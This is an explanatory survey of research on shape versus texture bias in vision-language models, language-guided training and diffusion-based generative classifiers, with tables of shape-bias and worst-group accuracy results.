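On the original cue-conflict images, people make 96 percent of their decisions by shape, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 makes 22 percent. Vision-language models mostly fall between the two, at around 60 percent. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a language model uses those features to answer a written question about the picture. Unlike ordinary classifiers, generative classifiers model what images of each class look like and choose the label under which the given image is most probable.

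### Testing models that answer in words

A vision-language model can answer with any text, so researchers need a rule for turning its answer into one of the 16 categories. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used two tests:

- **Answer options.** The prompt asks which option best describes the image, lists the categories from A to P, and tells the model to reply with a letter.
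- **Captions.** The prompt asks for a short description. A separate program converts the description and the 16 category names into lists of numbers and picks the category whose numbers are closest to the description's.

They tested 23 models with captions but only 19 with answer options, because the other four did not follow the instructions for that format. The table gives some of the results. The middle column is the share of images for which the model named either the shape or the texture.

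| Model | Shape bias, options | Either cue named, options | Shape bias, captions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen-VL Chat | | | 38.2% |

Among models that could do both tests, shape bias averaged 61.6 percent with options and 63.9 percent with captions. The increase over ResNet-50 reflects more shape answers as well as fewer texture answers. Multiplying the first two columns shows that InternVL-Chat 1.1 named the shape in 61 percent of the images and the texture in 28 percent, compared with 15 and 52 percent for ResNet-50.

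GPT-4V's low shape bias with captions is partly due to the scoring. About 60 percent of its captions mentioned none of the 16 categories, but the scoring program still assigned each to the nearest one. When Gavrikov and colleagues counted only captions that named a category, shape bias rose to 62.9 percent. GPT-4V also refused to answer about a tenth of the multiple-choice questions, which lowers the share of cues it named but does not affect its shape bias.

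GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 date from 2023, and there appear to be no published cue-conflict results for vision-language models released in 2026. The figures therefore describe models several generations old. They also come from the original images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* illustrates that contours from the texture picture can remain visible in these images.

### Encoder or language model?

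Many of these models use an image encoder from CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions. The encoder can be used without the language model to classify an image, by finding the category name whose CLIP features are most similar to the image's. Gavrikov and colleagues used these classifications to measure how much the language model changes the preference.

Eight of the 11 models compared share one CLIP encoder, which has a shape bias of 59.8 percent when used alone. The eight complete models, which add a language model to the encoder, ranged from 56.0 to 64.1 percent. Across all 11, adding the language model changed shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 points. Only four of the changes were statistically significant, two increases and two decreases.

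Changing the encoder has a much larger effect. CLIP with a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer has a shape bias of 20.8 percent, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, so training with captions is evidently not enough to make a model prefer shape. Further training on ImageNet labels cut the transformer version's shape bias from 59.8 to 32.1 percent, though it named either the shape or the texture about as often as before. This fits the earlier evidence that learning to label ImageNet photographs favours texture.

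Gavrikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bias arises in the language model. In the three models they examined, the language model gave nearly all the probability to a single answer, usually either the shape or the texture. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7 percent of the images. They infer that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model discards one.

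Some part of a vision-language model has to turn conflicting shape and texture cues into one answer. The language model could do this while mostly following whichever cue is stronger in the encoder's features. In LLaVA v1.5 7B, training the language model on instructions barely changed shape bias in captions, from 61.8 to 61.4 percent. The encoder seems to determine most of the bias, with the language model shifting it by a few points.

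Encoders can also respond unequally to other conflicting cues. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested CLIP on colour words in the wrong ink, such as "red" printed in blue. CLIP matched the image to the correct ink colour only about 20 percent of the time, and its features separated the images more by word than by colour. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters, about 78 percent of CLIP's answers followed the ink, although the image still contained letter shapes. The readable word caused the interference, so the result does not show that CLIP favours shape over colour. The study did not test object texture.

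A bias can also arise after the encoder. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a picture of a slanted line that points to one of 11 dots. People and all five models erred in the same direction. In the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the researchers could recover the correct dot from the encoder's features six to eight times more accurately than from the model's answers. The correct answer still dominated the language model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it. Similar measurements on cue-conflict images would be a better test than comparing final scores.

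### Changing the preference with a prompt

These models take instructions, so a user can ask them to focus on either shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". The shape prompt often changed the results little, while the texture prompt had a larger effect.

They then had another language model write new prompts, gave it the shape bias and accuracy each prompt produced, and asked it for better ones. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts lowered shape bias from 68 percent to 49 or raised it to 72, with little change in accuracy. Since the search used the test images, the prompts might work less well on new images.

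Altering the image changed the same model's shape bias far more than prompting did. Adding noise, which hides texture, raised it to 91.7 percent, and shuffling small squares of the image lowered it to 6.1 percent. With either change, the model's answer also more often matched neither the shape nor the texture. A prompt can only change how the language model uses the encoder's features, so we would expect this difference if those features largely determine the preference for shape or texture.

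Instructions also have a limited effect on people. In the original experiments, telling people to name the texture and ignore the shape reduced their shape bias from 96 to about 70 percent. A limited response to instructions therefore does not distinguish these models from people, although their shape biases without such instructions are far apart.

### Language as a training aid

Language can also influence a classifier that never produces text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of adding a fixed-weight language model to ordinary training.

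Explicit guidance uses a written description of each class. If N images are in the current batch, the training loss is:

L = L_class + λ · (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)²

L_class is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Vᵢⱼ is the similarity between the network's features for images i and j, and Tᵢⱼ is the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. If the descriptions of a wolf and a dog have a similarity of 0.8 but the image features have a similarity of 0.5, the pair adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the sum. The language model is needed only during training.

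Implicit guidance, which has no such term, passes the image encoder's features through layers from the language model before they reach the final classifier.

Gowda and colleagues used AdaIN to stylise TinyImageNet at three strengths. As stylisation increased, networks trained with either kind of guidance were more robust than those trained ordinarily. On a separate set of cue-conflict images, such as a car with the texture of a keyboard, the ordinary network mostly followed texture, while the guided ones relied much more on shape.

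Better recognition in general could explain part of the first result, because explicit guidance also raised accuracy on unaltered TinyImageNet photographs from 58.7 to 65.6 percent. This explanation is weaker for implicit guidance, which raised that accuracy only to 60.0 percent.

It is also unclear how much the meaning of the descriptions matters. Gowda and colleagues argue that it drives the gains from explicit guidance, and wrong descriptions did reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. But when networks classified gender with hair colour as the shortcut, correct descriptions raised accuracy from 61.3 to 72.1 percent, and wrong ones still raised it to 68.9 percent. With two classes, the descriptions supply only one number, the similarity between them. The rest of the added term pulls images of the same class together, which would not need a language model. These controls did not include the stylised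 images, so the shift towards shape could also come from pulling same-class images together.

### Choosing the label that makes the image most probable

An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

ŷ = arg max_y p(x | y) · p(y)

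Here p(y) is how common the class is. For the image tasks, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). To classify a picture, the program adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise, once for each possible label. It repeats this with many samples of noise and chooses the label with the smallest average error. If the average error is 0.12 with the label "duck" and 0.15 with "gull", the program chooses "duck".

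The argument for generative classifiers is that an ordinary classifier learns little more from an image once a shortcut gives it the right label. If the shortcut lets it assign that label a probability of 99.9 percent, its loss on the image is only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, which leaves almost no further training signal. A generative classifier still has to model the whole image, including the bird as well as the background. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in a text task, where the training signal from majority examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

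They compared the methods on five datasets with real or constructed shifts. They trained all the models from random weights and did not use group labels to choose the settings. The table gives accuracy in the worst group or, for the tissue slides, at a new hospital.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
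| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five benchmarks, though its lead on CelebA is negligible. Its gain on Waterbirds is very large, but pretrained networks have exceeded 90 percent there, so the result is mainly evidence about models trained only on that dataset.

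The models in the image comparisons also differ in design and size. The diffusion model has 395 million weights, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million, although larger ResNets did not help on Waterbirds. For the comments, Li and colleagues used the same architecture for both methods. Generative training raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7 to 61.4 percent but cut average accuracy from 91.4 to 79.8 percent.

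An experiment on simplified data suggests when the method should work. Li and colleagues generated data with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and about a thousand noise features. A simple generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight after 16 examples, while a discriminative one needed thousands to do the same. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. The generative classifier has an advantage because it tends to rely on whatever predicts the label most consistently, which may not be shape.

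None of the five datasets is stylised, and a stylised one could be difficult for a generative classifier. In the wood duck example, the thunderstorm style makes up 8 percent of the duck's training images and 83 percent of another bird's. If all the birds are equally common, a generative classifier that has learned these frequencies exactly will treat the style as ten-to-one evidence against "wood duck". It will still give the right answer if the bird's visible features outweigh this evidence. By Bayes' rule, a perfect discriminative classifier would reach the same probabilities, so any advantage must come from how the two methods learn from limited data. Style also changes the whole surface of the image, so a generative model may use much of its capacity to model it.

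The amount of computation is another obstacle. With 20 classes and 100 samples of noise, classifying one image would take 2,000 passes through the network. Li and colleagues describe the computation currently required as impractically high.

### Does generative training produce a shape bias?

Earlier results suggested that training a model to generate images makes it rely more on shape than on texture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported a shape bias of 99 percent for Imagen, 93 percent for Stable Diffusion and 92 percent for Parti, all text-to-image models. The previous record was 87 percent, set by ViT-22B, a discriminative vision transformer with 22 billion weights. But the three generative models also differed from ordinary classifiers in their size and training data.

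In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. Imagen receives images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. The researchers gave an ordinary CLIP model similarly degraded images without retraining it. The last column of the table gives accuracy across 17 sets of altered images.

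| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP (ViT-H-14) | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% |

Blurring the images gave a discriminative model the same shape bias as people. The model had not changed, so its new score reflects weaker texture in the images. A white background raised ResNet-50's score in a similar way. This explanation is convincing for Imagen but would need separate evidence for Stable Diffusion and Parti.

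Wolff and colleagues add that human vision also loses most of the fine detail in an image shown for 200 milliseconds, and that the best blur roughly matches this loss. The original gap between people and networks may therefore come partly from how much detail each had available, as well as from how they used it.

Generative training may still have an effect of its own. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained versions of one network on the same data and varied the balance between learning labels and modelling images. Shape bias rose steadily to almost 70 percent as the balance shifted towards modelling images. With the architecture and data fixed, this is a fairer comparison than one between Imagen and a ResNet.

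Chang Ortega and colleagues also conclude that a mixture of the two objectives gives the most human-like results on all six of their tests. For shape bias, their evidence is weak, because the score kept rising as the generative share increased, and the purely generative network has no reliable score because nobody trained it to name categories.
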